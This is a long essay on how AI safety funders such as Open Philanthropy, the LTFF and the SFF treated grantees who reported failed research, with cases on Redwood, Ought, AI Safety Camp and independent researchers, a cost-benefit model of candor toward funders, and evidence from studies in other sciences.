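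They also reported problems with how Redwood treated its staff, including burnout and dismissals with little warning. Thomas wrote that he felt bad that some people had had unexpectedly bad experiences there. He blamed these experiences partly on Redwood growing too quickly, which he considered its most important error so far. He agreed that Redwood was producing too little research. But he denied that the team had been ignorant of the field, and said it had reviewed the literature and consulted experts before starting on the classifier.

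Thomas called the rapid growth an unforced error because Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, had raised concerns about it several times. He explained that he had gone ahead anyway because he worried that waiting for a completely clear plan would slow Redwood's learning and deny people the chance to contribute. The critics' summary of this remark could be misread to mean that Karnofsky and Cotra had pushed Redwood to grow.

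Steinhardt objected to the critics' use of hindsight, arguing that after any ambitious project fails, one can tell a convincing story about why it was bound to. People had advised him against many of his most successful projects, expecting them to fail. He added that the classifier project was a success by academic standards, since a leading machine learning conference had accepted the paper.

But Steinhardt agreed with the critics on several points. The team had pursued two difficult goals at once: a classifier that would withstand any input an attacker might invent, and a definition of failure that depended on human judgment. Redwood mainly cared about withstanding attacks, and he thought the team should have begun with the simplest task that would test this. He also thought the follow-up work should have ended after a month or two. He agreed that some of the delay came from not knowing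 the literature, since the team was once stuck for weeks on a version of a standard problem.

Others in the discussion questioned whether the money could have done more elsewhere. Nuño Sempere, who had reviewed the LTFF's early grants, pointed out that the critics had compared Redwood's best paper with good papers by a few inexpensive researchers. He argued that this comparison didn't show Open Philanthropy could have bought better research with $20 million, because talented people who need little money may be rare. The critics responded with a list of academic groups and nonprofits that they believed could use more money.

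### Why Open Philanthropy kept funding Redwood

The critics suspected that personal ties, including Karnofsky's board seat, had helped Redwood. According to them, two of Redwood's leaders were or had been in relationships with an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and a board member was married to another. The critics did not say when the relationships took place or whether those grantmakers had any say over Redwood's grants, so it is hard to tell how serious the conflict of interest was. Open Philanthropy also paid Redwood for the use of its office.

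As one commenter noted, a board seat is also a normal way for a large donor to monitor how its money is spent. The concerns Karnofsky and Cotra raised suggest that people at Open Philanthropy were somewhat critical of Redwood. But Thomas didn't follow their advice, and Redwood evidently kept its funding. He didn't say when they gave the advice. If it was before August 2022, Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to Redwood when its own staff thought Redwood was growing too fast.

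The SFF's grants are some evidence that these ties don't fully explain Redwood's funding. Its recommenders were separate from Open Philanthropy's staff, and a panel funded Redwood both before and after the correction. But the field was small, so the recommenders and Open Philanthropy's staff may still have known the same people or relied on the same advisors.

Faith in Redwood's people explains the sequence of grants better than respect for their candor. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $9.42 million in 2021, when it had little to judge except the founders' reputations. When Redwood launched, Paul Christiano, another board member, said publicly that it had a good chance of significantly increasing the amount of useful applied alignment research over the next five to ten years. A funder who agreed with him had no reason to give up after one failed project. Thomas took a similar view in 2023,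 writing that most of Redwood's expected value came from futures where it produced more per dollar than it had so far.

Open Philanthropy made its August 2022 grant before the correction, so respect for candor can't explain it. Open Philanthropy may well have known by then that the results were weak, because Habryka had pointed this out under the original announcement and Karnofsky was on Redwood's board. Candor could have contributed to the June 2023 grant. Open Philanthropy could have learned most of what was in the September post about the classifier privately, but the post also showed that Redwood would correct an exaggerated claim in front of its peers. Open Philanthropy published no reason for the grant, so we can't tell whether this mattered much.

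Open Philanthropy's staff could watch Redwood's researchers at work in a shared office. This may have given the staff good reasons for confidence in the researchers, or made them reluctant to refuse people they knew. Both would have led to the same grants, so it is hard to tell them apart. An independent researcher in another city who published an equally frank account could not count on a funder knowing their other work so well.

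Convenience may also have helped, because staff time was scarce and renewing a grant to a familiar organization takes less of it than investigating a new one. In the 2023 discussion, an Open Philanthropy employee who had recently taken on much of its technical AI safety grantmaking wrote that they had spent all their time in late 2022 on applications from grantees hurt by the FTX collapse, and had not yet contacted academics whom Steinhardt had recommended.

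Shlegeris himself does not feel secure. In the podcast, he described hesitating over a million-dollar dataset. He worried about spending that much if Redwood could have made it for half the price, even if the result was as good as some of Open Philanthropy's $10 million grants. His friends at Open Philanthropy seemed to think he should be more confident about money. He did not attribute his caution to Redwood's past failures, and wondered whether he was just being a coward.

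## Smaller organizations since 2020 and the reasons given when support ended

Few organizations smaller than MIRI and Redwood have published both a dated account of weak results and enough about their income to compare the two. Ought, a nonprofit that tested whether many people could each do a small part of a hard mental task, is one of them. AI Safety Camp, a training program, is a useful comparison because it lost most of its funding without reporting any failure.

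### Ought's experiments

Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, founded Ought to study how people could delegate difficult thinking to machines and still trust the answers. As AI systems take on harder work, people may become unable to check it directly. Ought proposed "factored cognition", which means splitting a task into pieces so small that someone who sees only one piece can do it or check it. If this worked with people, developers might be able to build AI systems from small steps that people could verify.

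Open Philanthropy gave Ought $525,000 in May 2018. The reasons listed in Open Philanthropy's *Ought* include that Paul Christiano, its technical advisor, was excited about the plan and that Stuhlmüller seemed ready to notice problems and adjust his plans. Christiano was also funding Ought himself. Daniel Dewey, who investigated the grant, expected to lean strongly toward renewing it if the research progress impressed Open Philanthropy and its advisors, and he considered other measures of success less important.

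By October 2019, more than 60 participants were spending over 150 hours a week on Ought's experiments. The following January, Ought (2020) described one experiment in detail. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations from the review, and a second expert picked quotations that undermined each step. Each judge saw only one step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four judges rated each step, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

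Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the longer arguments, the most favorable scoring rule accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, an overall accuracy of 69%. But the team chose this rule after seeing the data. Under other rules, accuracy was as low as 55%, hardly better than guessing.

The judges often disagreed with each other, and some of their mistakes came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the details showing that they were adults were too scattered across the review to fit in a short quotation.

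Ought called the method "brittle in its current form". It thought larger arguments, more kinds of evidence and better instructions would help, but it hadn't tried any of these. It also couldn't tell whether the longer arguments had really done better than the shorter ones. This mattered because Ought hoped eventually to evaluate claims about whole collections of books.

Ought reported this weak result frankly but did not say that factored cognition had failed. It also did not run the follow-up experiments. According to *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*, Ought had wrapped up this line of experiments at the end of 2019, before the January report came out. A reader on LessWrong later asked whether that report had been the last one, what had happened, and what this implied for factored cognition. An explicit answer would have been useful to other researchers.

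Ought moved from experiments to software. In October 2020, its *Judgmental forecasting today* introduced Elicit, a tool for making forecasts, and listed factored cognition among several "yet unproven" approaches. By 2022 Elicit had become an assistant for finding and reading research papers, because the team had concluded that good forecasts depended mostly on good research. Its staff said they were still using factored cognition. For example, to find out whether a study was double-blind, Elicit could use a small model to check whether a particular paragraph mentioned a placebo. Because Ought kept using the idea after it gave up the experiments, it is hard to say when, or even whether, the agenda failed.

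### Who paid for Ought

Ought (2020) announced in February that it had raised $3.8 million, more than two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki's *Ought* lists later grants without naming the funders. EA Forum's *Ought* gives a total of nearly $800,000 from the SFF, which makes sense if the 2021 grant came from the SFF and the total includes Tallinn's separate donation.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Ought's work at the time |
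|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $525,000 | Planning its first prototypes |
| October 2018 and April 2019 | LTFF | $60,000 | Experiments |
| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $1 million over two years | Last experiments |
| January 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $1.59 million | Report of the weak result |
| Announced February 2020 | Christiano, Tallinn and the SFF | $1.15 million | Report of the weak result |
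| July 2021 | Probably the SFF | $542,000 | Elicit |
| May 2022 | FTX's Future Fund | $5 million | Elicit |
| January 2023 | Unknown | $358,000 | Elicit |

Good Ventures' *Ought* puts the January 2020 grant at $1.33 million. The difference is the $260,000 that was supposed to come from a partnership with the donors Ben Delo and Effective Giving.

Open Philanthropy probably decided on the January 2020 grant before or around January 11, when Ought's report came out. Its committee set the amount, and Open Philanthropy gave the same stock explanation as it had for MIRI. Dewey had planned yearly calls with Stuhlmüller, so he may well have known how the experiments were going. If the committee knew too, it approved the grant despite the weak result. Open Philanthropy did not say whether the research had met Dewey's 2018 condition of looking impressive.

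Open Philanthropy's support for Ought then seems to have stopped. In July 2022 the total was still about $3.1 million, the sum of the three grants. Ought and MIRI both received their last known general support from Open Philanthropy in early 2020, through the same committee. MIRI then admitted a failure outright and Ought didn't, yet neither appears to have received another such grant. This makes it less likely that MIRI lost the funding because of its admission, but doesn't rule it out, since Open Philanthropy could have had a different reason in each case. Both organizations soon found large sums elsewhere.

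Later funders were paying for Elicit. Their grants show that Ought could still raise money after a disappointing experiment, but they are little evidence of whether anyone valued its honesty. The change of direction would not have looked like a broken promise either, because Ought had told Open Philanthropy in 2018 that it expected to do more applied work over time, depending on how the research went, and Open Philanthropy had seen the plan's flexibility as a strength.

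In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that it had turned Elicit into a separate company, which had raised $9 million. Most of Ought's staff moved there. Ought kept a stake and expected to do very little itself for the next few years. Its grants ended because its product had found investors, although a list of grants that stops in 2023 would suggest that it had failed.

### AI Safety Camp loses its funding

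AI Safety Camp puts people who are new to the field into small teams that work on a project for a few months, usually online and alongside a job or a degree. It started in 2018, and its first eight editions had 251 participants. In January 2024, its organizers wrote in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (Remmelt and Linsefors, 2024) that they were running the ninth edition without funds and would not run a tenth unless someone paid for it.

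Part of the problem was the collapse of FTX, whose money had funded some of the camp's earlier grants. The organizers set aside $255,000 in case FTX's creditors demanded the money back. In June 2023 they froze a year of salary for three people, and the one who ran operations had to leave. They still had $99,000 from the SFF, but could spend it only on participants' stipends.

The organizers had $7,000 in pledges on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, and would receive the money only if pledges reached $28,000, enough for a minimal edition in which they got the projects started and then left the teams to work on their own. A full edition with stipends would have cost about $313,000.

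Oliver Habryka had assessed the camp for the LTFF and explained his decision in a comment on the LessWrong version of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. He had looked mainly at the people who would lead projects in the 2023 edition. He was unexcited by almost all of them and by their research directions, and he thought their quality was markedly lower than in earlier years. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were so few that he recommended against a grant. He still felt good about the LTFF's grants to earlier camps.

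The camp's organizers said the same person had evaluated them for both the LTFF and the SFF in the previous round, and one organizer's reply to Habryka suggests that he was the evaluator. When they approached him again, he was too busy for a full evaluation, but he guessed that he wouldn't be very interested in most of the new projects, or in a group of projects aimed at restricting AI development. The two funds' loss of interest in the camp may therefore have largely reflected one person's opinion rather than two independent judgments.

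Open Philanthropy's role is less clear. The organizers had not applied to its main programs, which they thought didn't suit them. In early 2023 they sent it a short application to replace their FTX money, and it turned them down. One of them, Remmelt, had publicly criticized Open Philanthropy for supporting leading AI companies and imagined that its staff hadn't liked this. He didn't claim to know that it had affected the decision.

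### The camp's evidence of impact

The organizers had paid Arb Research, a consultancy, to assess the camp. Its preliminary estimate was that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 spent. Arb assumed that about 100 people a year would take part, that 5% to 10% of them would become researchers, and that the camp would cost $60,000 to $300,000 a year. The most favorable combination of these figures gives $6,000 per researcher and the least favorable gives $60,000. The other two combinations give $12,000 and $30,000, the ends of the published range.

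Arb used the camp's past success rate to judge its future budgets, which doesn't really answer Habryka's objection that the newer editions were worse than the ones that had produced those successes. Arb's analysis also doesn't show how many of these people would have become researchers anyway.

Alumni could answer that second question better, at least for themselves. Lucius Bushnaq, who works at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thought there was a good chance he would never have entered the field without the camp. He had given it €5,000 because the lack of funding seemed "insane" to him. Six alumni were working at Apollo, including both of its founders. Marius Hobbhahn, another participant, found the camp less useful than MATS, a selective program that pairs people with established mentors. But he guessed that the camp cost about a fiftieth as much, and thought it clearly worth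 continuing.

Thomas Kwa, a commenter, was more skeptical and put the chance that funders had a good reason for saying no at over 30%. He noted, among other things, that all but two of the papers on the camp's list dated from 2021 or earlier, and that Remmelt had promoted writing that Kwa was fairly sure was worthless. Linsefors replied that most of the camp's value came from what people learned there, and that many alumni had published work missing from the list. She also volunteered that one participant in the previous edition regretted joining because they would have learned more by spending the time on something else.

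The camp survived, and in April 2024 its organizers announced a tenth edition. That December, in *Funding Case*, Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch (2024) asked for money for an eleventh. They offered a version with ten projects for $15,000 and one with 25 projects for $40,000.

Habryka's decision is one of the few in this field where an evaluator has publicly explained refusing a named organization. He thought well of the camp's past results but turned it down because he expected less of the next edition. An evaluator who decides this way might favor an organization that reports a failure but has a convincing new plan over one with a good record and a weak plan. MIRI had no new plan when it reported its failure in 2020, and this may have counted against it more than the report did.

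### Why money became scarce

When AI Safety Camp was looking for money, more applicants had been competing for less funding since FTX collapsed, and Good Ventures was about to narrow its giving.

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of areas, which made up less than 5% of its yearly giving, and by default not enter new ones in the near term. Habryka put its giving through Open Philanthropy at about $600 million a year, so 5% would be about $30 million. By comparison, the LTFF had given less than $35 million in total.

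Good Ventures didn't publish a full list of the areas. They appear to have included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, the possible moral status of AI systems, and support for the rationalist community. Open Philanthropy had already told the affected grantees, and it apologized to them. It also warned that any grant that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention would face a higher bar.

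Some of this was temporary. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy wrote that Good Ventures was again open to work on the moral status of AI systems and would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work. A researcher it turned down in 2024 could therefore have become eligible again without doing anything differently.

Since the 2024 decision, it has also been harder for outsiders to tell who turned a project down. Open Philanthropy's staff may like a project that Good Ventures won't fund. They can then recommend it to other donors, who decline most of these recommendations. When those donors decline, outsiders see only that Open Philanthropy made no grant, just as they would if its staff had rejected the project.

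### The dispute over what refusals mean

Habryka has given the broadest explanation of Open Philanthropy's refusals. In 2024 he wrote that hardly any of the organizations he had been excited about could still get its money, naming MIRI, the LTFF, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and his own Lightcone Infrastructure, among others. He believed that Moskovitz had become more concerned about reputation, and that Open Philanthropy now avoided anyone who might say weird or controversial things or become its political opponent. In his view it couldn't admit this without causing controversy, so it gave grantees less and less until they took the hint or lost all their funding.

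Habryka had lost funding himself, so he has both direct knowledge and a grievance. He described his account as speculation, though he was quite confident of the broad trends. Part of it is hard to test because he expects Open Philanthropy to stay silent about its reasons, as it mostly did long before 2023. He thought Redwood probably couldn't get Open Philanthropy's money if it tried, though he stressed that he was quite uncertain. But Redwood later received $1.1 million through the 2025 call for proposals.

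He places the change between mid-2023 and early 2024, long after MIRI's last grant ran out and after Open Philanthropy had apparently stopped funding Ought. He also thought that Open Philanthropy had still funded almost everyone on his list in 2022, directly or indirectly. Even if his theory is right about Lightcone, something else must explain the earlier cases.

In late 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, responded to what he considered common misconceptions. He wrote that Open Philanthropy declined most of the opportunities it saw, and that people could not infer the reason from the rejection alone. Often the staff thought the work was good but had other priorities that quarter, or thought another funder suited it better. Most of the guesses he had seen about the reasons were wrong, he wrote. He also said that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds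 of people who disagreed with it in major ways, and that over the past year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors, some of it to organizations that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding.

Muehlhauser could see the real reasons, while Habryka mostly had to guess. But Muehlhauser didn't disclose them for any of the disputed organizations, so readers have to take his word that the guesses were wrong. When a commenter pressed him, he confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center policy advocacy, but he disputed the extent of this and said other donors had millions available for such work. Habryka replied that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, so its preferences mattered far more than anyone else's. Muehlhauser denied the figure, and they didn't resolve the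 disagreement.

Moskovitz gave his own reasons in comments on the announcement. He had once treated money as almost unlimited and assumed the same of everything else a grant requires. But he felt responsible for what grantees did, couldn't get to know them all, and had disagreed with the outcomes too often to trust grantees by default. He didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgment on this enough either. He had first tried narrower cuts, but couldn't predict well enough which grants he would come to regret. So he withdrew from areas that combined "low conviction + highest pain potential", even where he might be giving up something valuable.

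He insisted that reputation was only part of the reason, and some of his examples support this. For instance, he wasn't convinced that money for insects would do more good than the same money for chickens or pigs. But he and Habryka both describe whole groups of grantees losing support because of what they were associated with, without anyone first checking how good each one's work was. They disagree mainly about whether this was reasonable for a donor with limited time.

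None of the three mentions an organization losing money because it had reported that its research failed. Habryka thinks the danger lies in voicing unpopular opinions or criticizing Good Ventures and its allies, and Remmelt had a similar worry about AI Safety Camp. A funder could resent such remarks and still welcome a frank account of a failed experiment, which would embarrass only the grantee, if anyone.

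### How much a cut can prove

When an organization loses funding after admitting failure, the cut is stronger evidence that funders penalize candor if few other organizations are losing money. Suppose that 50% of comparable grantees lose support in a bad year, and that a penalty would raise this to 75% for those who admit failure. A cut after an admission is then only 1.5 times as likely with the penalty as without it, so someone who initially put the chance of a penalty at 50% should raise it to 60%. If only 10% normally lost support and the penalty raised this to 35%, the same cut would justify raising it to 78%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

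Most cuts from late 2022 onward are weak evidence of how funders treat reported failure, because so many organizations were losing funding at once. For the same reason, a renewal in those years is stronger evidence. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $5.3 million in June 2023, seven months after FTX collapsed, when plenty of other applicants needed money and it could easily have turned down an organization that had publicly fallen short.

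A shortage of funding doesn't explain the earlier cases, however. Open Philanthropy didn't renew MIRI's last grant when it ran out around the start of 2022, a time when FTX was still giving money away and was about to give Ought $5 million.

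## What independent researchers risk when they admit failure

An organization that loses a grant usually has some time to adjust. MIRI still had a year left on its largest grant when it reported failure, and Redwood could spend its general support on whatever it tried next. Open Philanthropy once paid for that time with an "exit grant." It had given $300,000 over two years to Future of Research, a nonprofit that tries to improve how scientists work, and then felt unable to evaluate the group properly. The final grant of $150,000 gave the group another year, at the old rate, to find other money.

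Alignment researchers who work alone on personal grants seldom get a year's notice that their funding will stop. They lose their income when the grant ends, and they have no colleagues whose work might impress the next funder if their own does not.

### Living on short grants

The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes nine fictionalized borderline applications. Only one, for a three-year PhD project, clearly ran for more than a year. Another asked for $25,000 to spend four months finishing a book. Each description lists what the applicants had already achieved, such as published papers or a volunteer program that grew from 20 people to more than 150. None mentions an earlier project that failed, but the fund was writing for donors and may have left such details out.

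A good record can make the next grant easy to get. Bergal and colleagues report a $50,000 recommendation for six months of open-ended research by John Wentworth, whose earlier work had consistently impressed the fund. An applicant whose last six months had produced nothing would need to give the fund another reason to trust them.

Independent researchers also had few places to apply. Until 2026 an individual could try the LTFF, approach a private donor, or find a charity willing to sponsor an application to the SFF. One funder's bad impression of an applicant could affect how the next one judged them, as may have happened to AI Safety Camp. This is more likely on Lightcone Commons, where later panels can read some of what earlier evaluators wrote.

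Newer funders may make independent researchers less dependent on the older ones. UK AISI, the British government's institute for AI security, leads the Alignment Project, which launched in July 2025 with backers including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. The project has announced its first 60 grants, and total support has reached £27 million. How much this helps independent researchers depends on how well they can compete with established research teams.

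### People who wrote about it

Richard Möhn spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher while living in Kagoshima, Japan. Paul Christiano paid for nine months of this between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had settled on $5,000 a month, which had to cover social insurance and savings for gaps between grants. He wrote software based on Christiano's ideas, then ran experiments on how mistakes by human supervisors would affect one of Christiano's proposed training methods.

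Möhn thought his results weren't obviously good enough to persuade Christiano to continue. The LTFF and the EA Foundation Fund, a smaller fund with similar interests, both rejected his applications. AI Safety Camp accepted him and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find the money to support himself during the camp.

Möhn announced in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (March 2020) that he was giving up. He insisted that people had treated him well, and he blamed his own choices. He knew too little mathematics and machine learning, had jumped between areas, and had tried to produce results and get hired before he had studied enough. Preparing a job application used to take him up to a week, during which he did no research. He had also procrastinated, and got this under control only when his funding was about to run out.

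Readers responded warmly to the post. One thought it helped newcomers to see what it looks like when things don't work out, and a master's student in a similar position decided to look for a suitable area faster. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, the version republished on his own site, rmoehn (2020) calls the post his most popular on LessWrong. He soon found a software job that he considered high-impact, and by that October he was coordinating applications for the next AI Safety Camp. The admission didn't make him an outcast, and it can't explain the two rejections, because they came first.

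Jay Bailey, a software engineer from Brisbane, had an LTFF grant until early 2023 to retrain for alignment research. He then accepted six months of funding for an interpretability project and found that he wasn't suited to interpretability. He had tried to join an interpretability mentorship program, but his teammate did most of the work on their trial project, and when they split up he had no idea how to continue.

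Bailey's *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* describes how, while funded, he took over engineering chores for his collaborator, Joseph Bloom, who was much better at the research. Their final write-up contains some of Bailey's figures, but he wrote that the analysis was basically all Bloom's. He doesn't name the funder or say whether he told them about the change. Around the end of 2023, the British government's new AI safety task force hired him. One reader thanked him for his honesty, saying that people otherwise see only the experiments that worked. Bailey agreed and added that people also need a rule for when to stop. His had been to leave the field if he couldn't get a job in it and two funding applications failed.

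A more recent account is boristhebrave (2025), in *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*. The author was on a sabbatical, teaching themselves AI safety through small projects, and wrote up three that hadn't gone anywhere:

- Other researchers had found that language models add numbers by representing them as angles. The author looked for a similar trick in multiplication and found no sign of the angles.
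- A small network trained to memorize random facts stored about two bits per adjustable number. The author later learned that this was a standard result.
- A new, cheaper tool for splitting a model's internal activity into meaningful parts worked slightly better after some changes, but not well enough to justify more time.

The main complaint on LessWrong about *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* was that the author was too modest. One commenter wouldn't call any of the projects failures, because each had produced code and a write-up, which most failed projects never do. The commenter would have preferred to read about projects abandoned earlier and about obvious blunders. In response, the author dropped "failed" from the title of the sequel, *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)*. By then the author had joined MATS, a mentorship program, and was working with Redwood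 Research. It isn't clear whether MATS had accepted the author before the first post was published, so we can't conclude that it did so despite the reported failures.

Unlike independent researchers, David Matolcsi had a salary during his 15 months on the theory team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to explain the behavior of neural networks with something like mathematical arguments. He wrote in *David Matolcsi's Shortform* in 2025 that he had been very skeptical from the start. After eight months, two visiting friends noticed that he changed the subject whenever they asked about his research. He stayed for another seven months, which he attributed largely to "cowardice". He was bad at coding, thought of himself as a mathematician, and feared he would not find another job.

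That fear turned out to be wrong. When he applied elsewhere, the European AI Office and the UK's AI institute both made him offers, and he thought Redwood probably would have too. But he still felt "intense shame" when he wrote publicly about why he didn't believe in ARC's research, which he compared to describing a year spent on a perpetual motion machine.

A former colleague replied that the objections were much more complicated than this suggested, but took no position on whether they were fatal. Matolcsi acknowledged that he might have misunderstood the basics, and said that ARC had been a very good place to work and receptive to his doubts. Nobody in the discussion treated him as disloyal. Given this disagreement, his posts are one researcher's verdict rather than an admission by ARC that its agenda failed.

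Readers have been kind even about avoidable mistakes. In *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, the organizer reported that 298 people had signed up and about 15 had taken part. The program started two weeks late, partly because the organizer had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants and then found that nobody else could write it. One reader saw high value in "failing ambitiously and visibly" and looked forward to the organizer's future failures. The organizer has since moved to CEEALAR, formerly the EA Hotel, which is close to how Habryka had hoped people would use it.

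### The accounts nobody wrote

None of these writers reported losing money or a job because of what they had published, but none clearly had a funding renewal at stake. Möhn had already received his rejections and was leaving. Bailey and Matolcsi had new jobs. The writer on sabbatical mentions no funder. We would learn more about the risk from an equally frank account published a month before a funder decided whether to renew the writer's funding.

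The evidence leaves out people who failed and kept quiet, and it nearly left out one who eventually wrote about it. *Retrospective 12 [sic] months since MIRI* describes a researcher's own year after their full-time contract work on a MIRI project ended. They gave themselves until the end of the month to decide which kind of safety research was worth doing, but spent two more months ruminating. They became too embarrassed by their lack of progress to want to talk to people, began to dread sitting down at their desk, and never published a summary of that period's work. We know about it only because things later went well enough, with a training course, a research project and a job in AI security, for them to write about the whole year.

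People also choose which failures to report. The author on sabbatical wrote up only the projects that "still have something to say".

These gaps probably make admitting failure look safer than it is, because people whose careers recovered have more reason to tell their story. Someone who thought a funder had punished them for honesty could complain publicly, but might then offend the few funders they had left.

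### A model of the choice

Suppose a researcher's grant is about to end, the project has failed, and the funder wants a report. The researcher can say plainly that it failed, or write vaguely about promising directions. Let V be the value of a renewal, p the chance of getting it after a candid report, and r the chance after a vague one. A candid report also gives the researcher a reputation worth G. If the report is vague, there is a chance q that someone finds out, in which case the researcher loses L.

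The candid report is then worth pV + G, and the vague one rV − qL. Candor pays when

G + qL > (r − p)V

An independent researcher who admits failure loses, in expectation, the drop in the chance of grant renewal multiplied by the value of the renewal. In return, the researcher gains a better reputation and no longer risks having the failure exposed.

V is how much better off the researcher would be with the grant than with their next best option, not the size of the grant. A programmer who could earn more in industry might lose no money if the funder said no, and V would then be only how much they preferred research. G and L must exclude any effect on this renewal, because p and r already cover it. If the funder sees through a vague report before deciding, this lowers r, and q covers only discovery after the decision.

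In an example with invented numbers, a vague report gives a 50% chance of renewal and a candid one gives 40%. The researcher has savings for six months and several funders to try, so V is $40,000. Candor costs 10% of V, or $4,000. If G is $3,000, q is 20% and L is $10,000, candor brings in G + qL, or $5,000, so it is better by $1,000.

The table changes the researcher's circumstances. Its last column shows how far candor could lower the chance of renewal before it stopped paying.

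| Situation | V | G | q | L | G + qL | Break-even drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several funders, six months of savings | $40,000 | $3,000 | 20% | $10,000 | $5,000 | 12.5 points |
| Several funders, one month of savings | $60,000 | $1,500 | 20% | $5,000 | $2,500 | 4 points |
| One dominant funder that rarely checks | $60,000 | $1,000 | 20% | $20,000 | $5,000 | 8 points |
| One dominant funder that often checks | $60,000 | $1,000 | 40% | $20,000 | $9,000 | 15 points |

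A researcher with one month of savings may have to leave the field if the renewal is refused, so the renewal is worth more. G and L both shrink, because reputation among alignment researchers matters little to someone about to leave. With the same 10-point drop in the chance of renewal, candor now costs $6,000 and brings in $2,500.

A dominant funder gives a researcher reasons both to admit failure and to be vague about it. V is higher because nobody else would fund the work, and G is lower because there are few other funders to impress. But L doubles, because being caught would cut off the researcher's only source of funding. Whether candor is the better choice then depends mostly on how often the funder checks. At a 20% checking rate, the researcher does slightly better by being vague, while at 40%, candor leaves the researcher $3,000 better off.

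Small changes to these guesses reverse the answer, so a real researcher can't rely on the model to decide whether to admit failure. It does show that they should first try to find out whether the funder will examine the work itself. If it will, as the LTFF did for renewals, r is close to p and admitting failure carries almost no risk.

The model omits private disclosure and the benefit of a public report to other researchers. Researchers can be frank with the funder in private and say nothing in public, which may protect the relationship but doesn't help anyone else. If a public report costs its author $3,500 and saves two strangers six months each, the field is better off even though the author is worse off. Many people would publish it anyway because they think they should.

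### Evidence from other sciences

Nobody has measured G or L for alignment researchers, but studies have examined how errors affect scientists' reputations. For *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016) surveyed 4,786 American adults, 428 undergraduates and 313 psychology researchers. Participants read that "Researcher X" had published an interesting result, and rated X's ability and ethics. They then rated X again after reading each of several versions of what happened next.

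In one sequel, X repeats the study, fails to get the same result and publishes the failure. Among the American adults, this raised X's rating for ability by 0.26 standard deviations and for ethics by 0.44. If X dismissed the failure instead, the ratings fell by 0.34 for ability and 0.29 for ethics. They fell most when X moved on to other questions without following up, by 0.50 for ability and 0.40 for ethics. Publishing the failure raised X's ethics rating more than a successful replication by someone else, which raised it by 0.28.

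The researchers mostly gave similar answers, but were more forgiving of someone who moved on. They also compared a scientist with boring but certain results to one with exciting but uncertain results. They considered the first a better scientist but the second more likely to get and keep a job, both by wide margins. In the model, G may be real even if p is no higher. A fund manager could admire a candid applicant and still give the money to someone with a more exciting plan.

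The survey's results apply only partly to independent researchers. Participants knew nothing about X except the story and risked no money on their opinion. X had also already published a successful result, whereas an independent researcher may be reporting that their first project failed.

Scientists may overestimate the damage. *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (Fetterman and Sassenberg, 2015) reports data from 281 published scientists. These scientists consistently expected a failed replication to harm their own careers more than a colleague's, according to McKelvey's *Scientist's reputation may not crumble when research is scrutinized, study says*. Matolcsi's fear of finding no other work fits this pattern. It is harder to say that someone with a month of savings is worrying too much, because they could judge the damage to their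 reputation correctly and still run out of money.

In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) studied 667 retracted papers whose authors had no other retractions, and tracked citations to 45,039 earlier papers by the same people. They compared each earlier paper with others from the same field and year that had almost the same citations before the retraction. On average, citations to the earlier work fell by 6.9% a year. The loss reached 12.5% after five years when the authors had not reported the error themselves, but there was no statistically significant loss when they had.

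Lu and colleagues found that citations to a retracted paper fell by more than 80% whether or not its authors had reported the error themselves. Authors who reported it fared better only in citations to their other work, and they had an average of 26 other papers. Newcomers may have no other work to protect. The difference between the two groups may not be due to honesty, since Lu and colleagues note that authors may be more likely to report innocent mistakes. A failed alignment project also doesn't normally suggest fraud, as a retraction can, so the penalty for silence and the benefit of admitting failure are probably both smaller.

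The least encouraging study, *The Null Result Penalty* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2024), tested how economists judge results that show no effect. About 500 economists from the world's top 200 departments each read descriptions of four hypothetical studies based on real ones (University of Copenhagen, 2023). They considered a study less publishable, less important and of lower quality if it had found no effect. They even thought it had measured less precisely, although the sample size and precision were the same. Journal editors, despite their experience, were about as biased as PhD students.

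The economists' tendency to attribute negative results to poor work probably carries over best to alignment funding, because a fund manager reading about a failed project must also judge whether the idea was wrong or the researcher did poor work. Fund managers who share that tendency will mistake many real negative results for badly run projects. But the penalty for negative results was larger when experts had predicted a large effect, so it may be milder at a fund like the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), whose managers often expected projects to fail.

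Alignment shows hints of the same bias. Matolcsi suggested that beginners should repeat well-known experiments on newer models. A commenter with hiring experience replied that they wouldn't have counted this as strong evidence of research skill, and apologized for being part of the problem. Others thought such work would compare well with typical MATS projects. ARC's researchers also published a paper at a leading machine learning conference even though, according to Matolcsi, the method inspired by their agenda did worse than the baseline. A reader had taken the paper as a sign that the approach was working.

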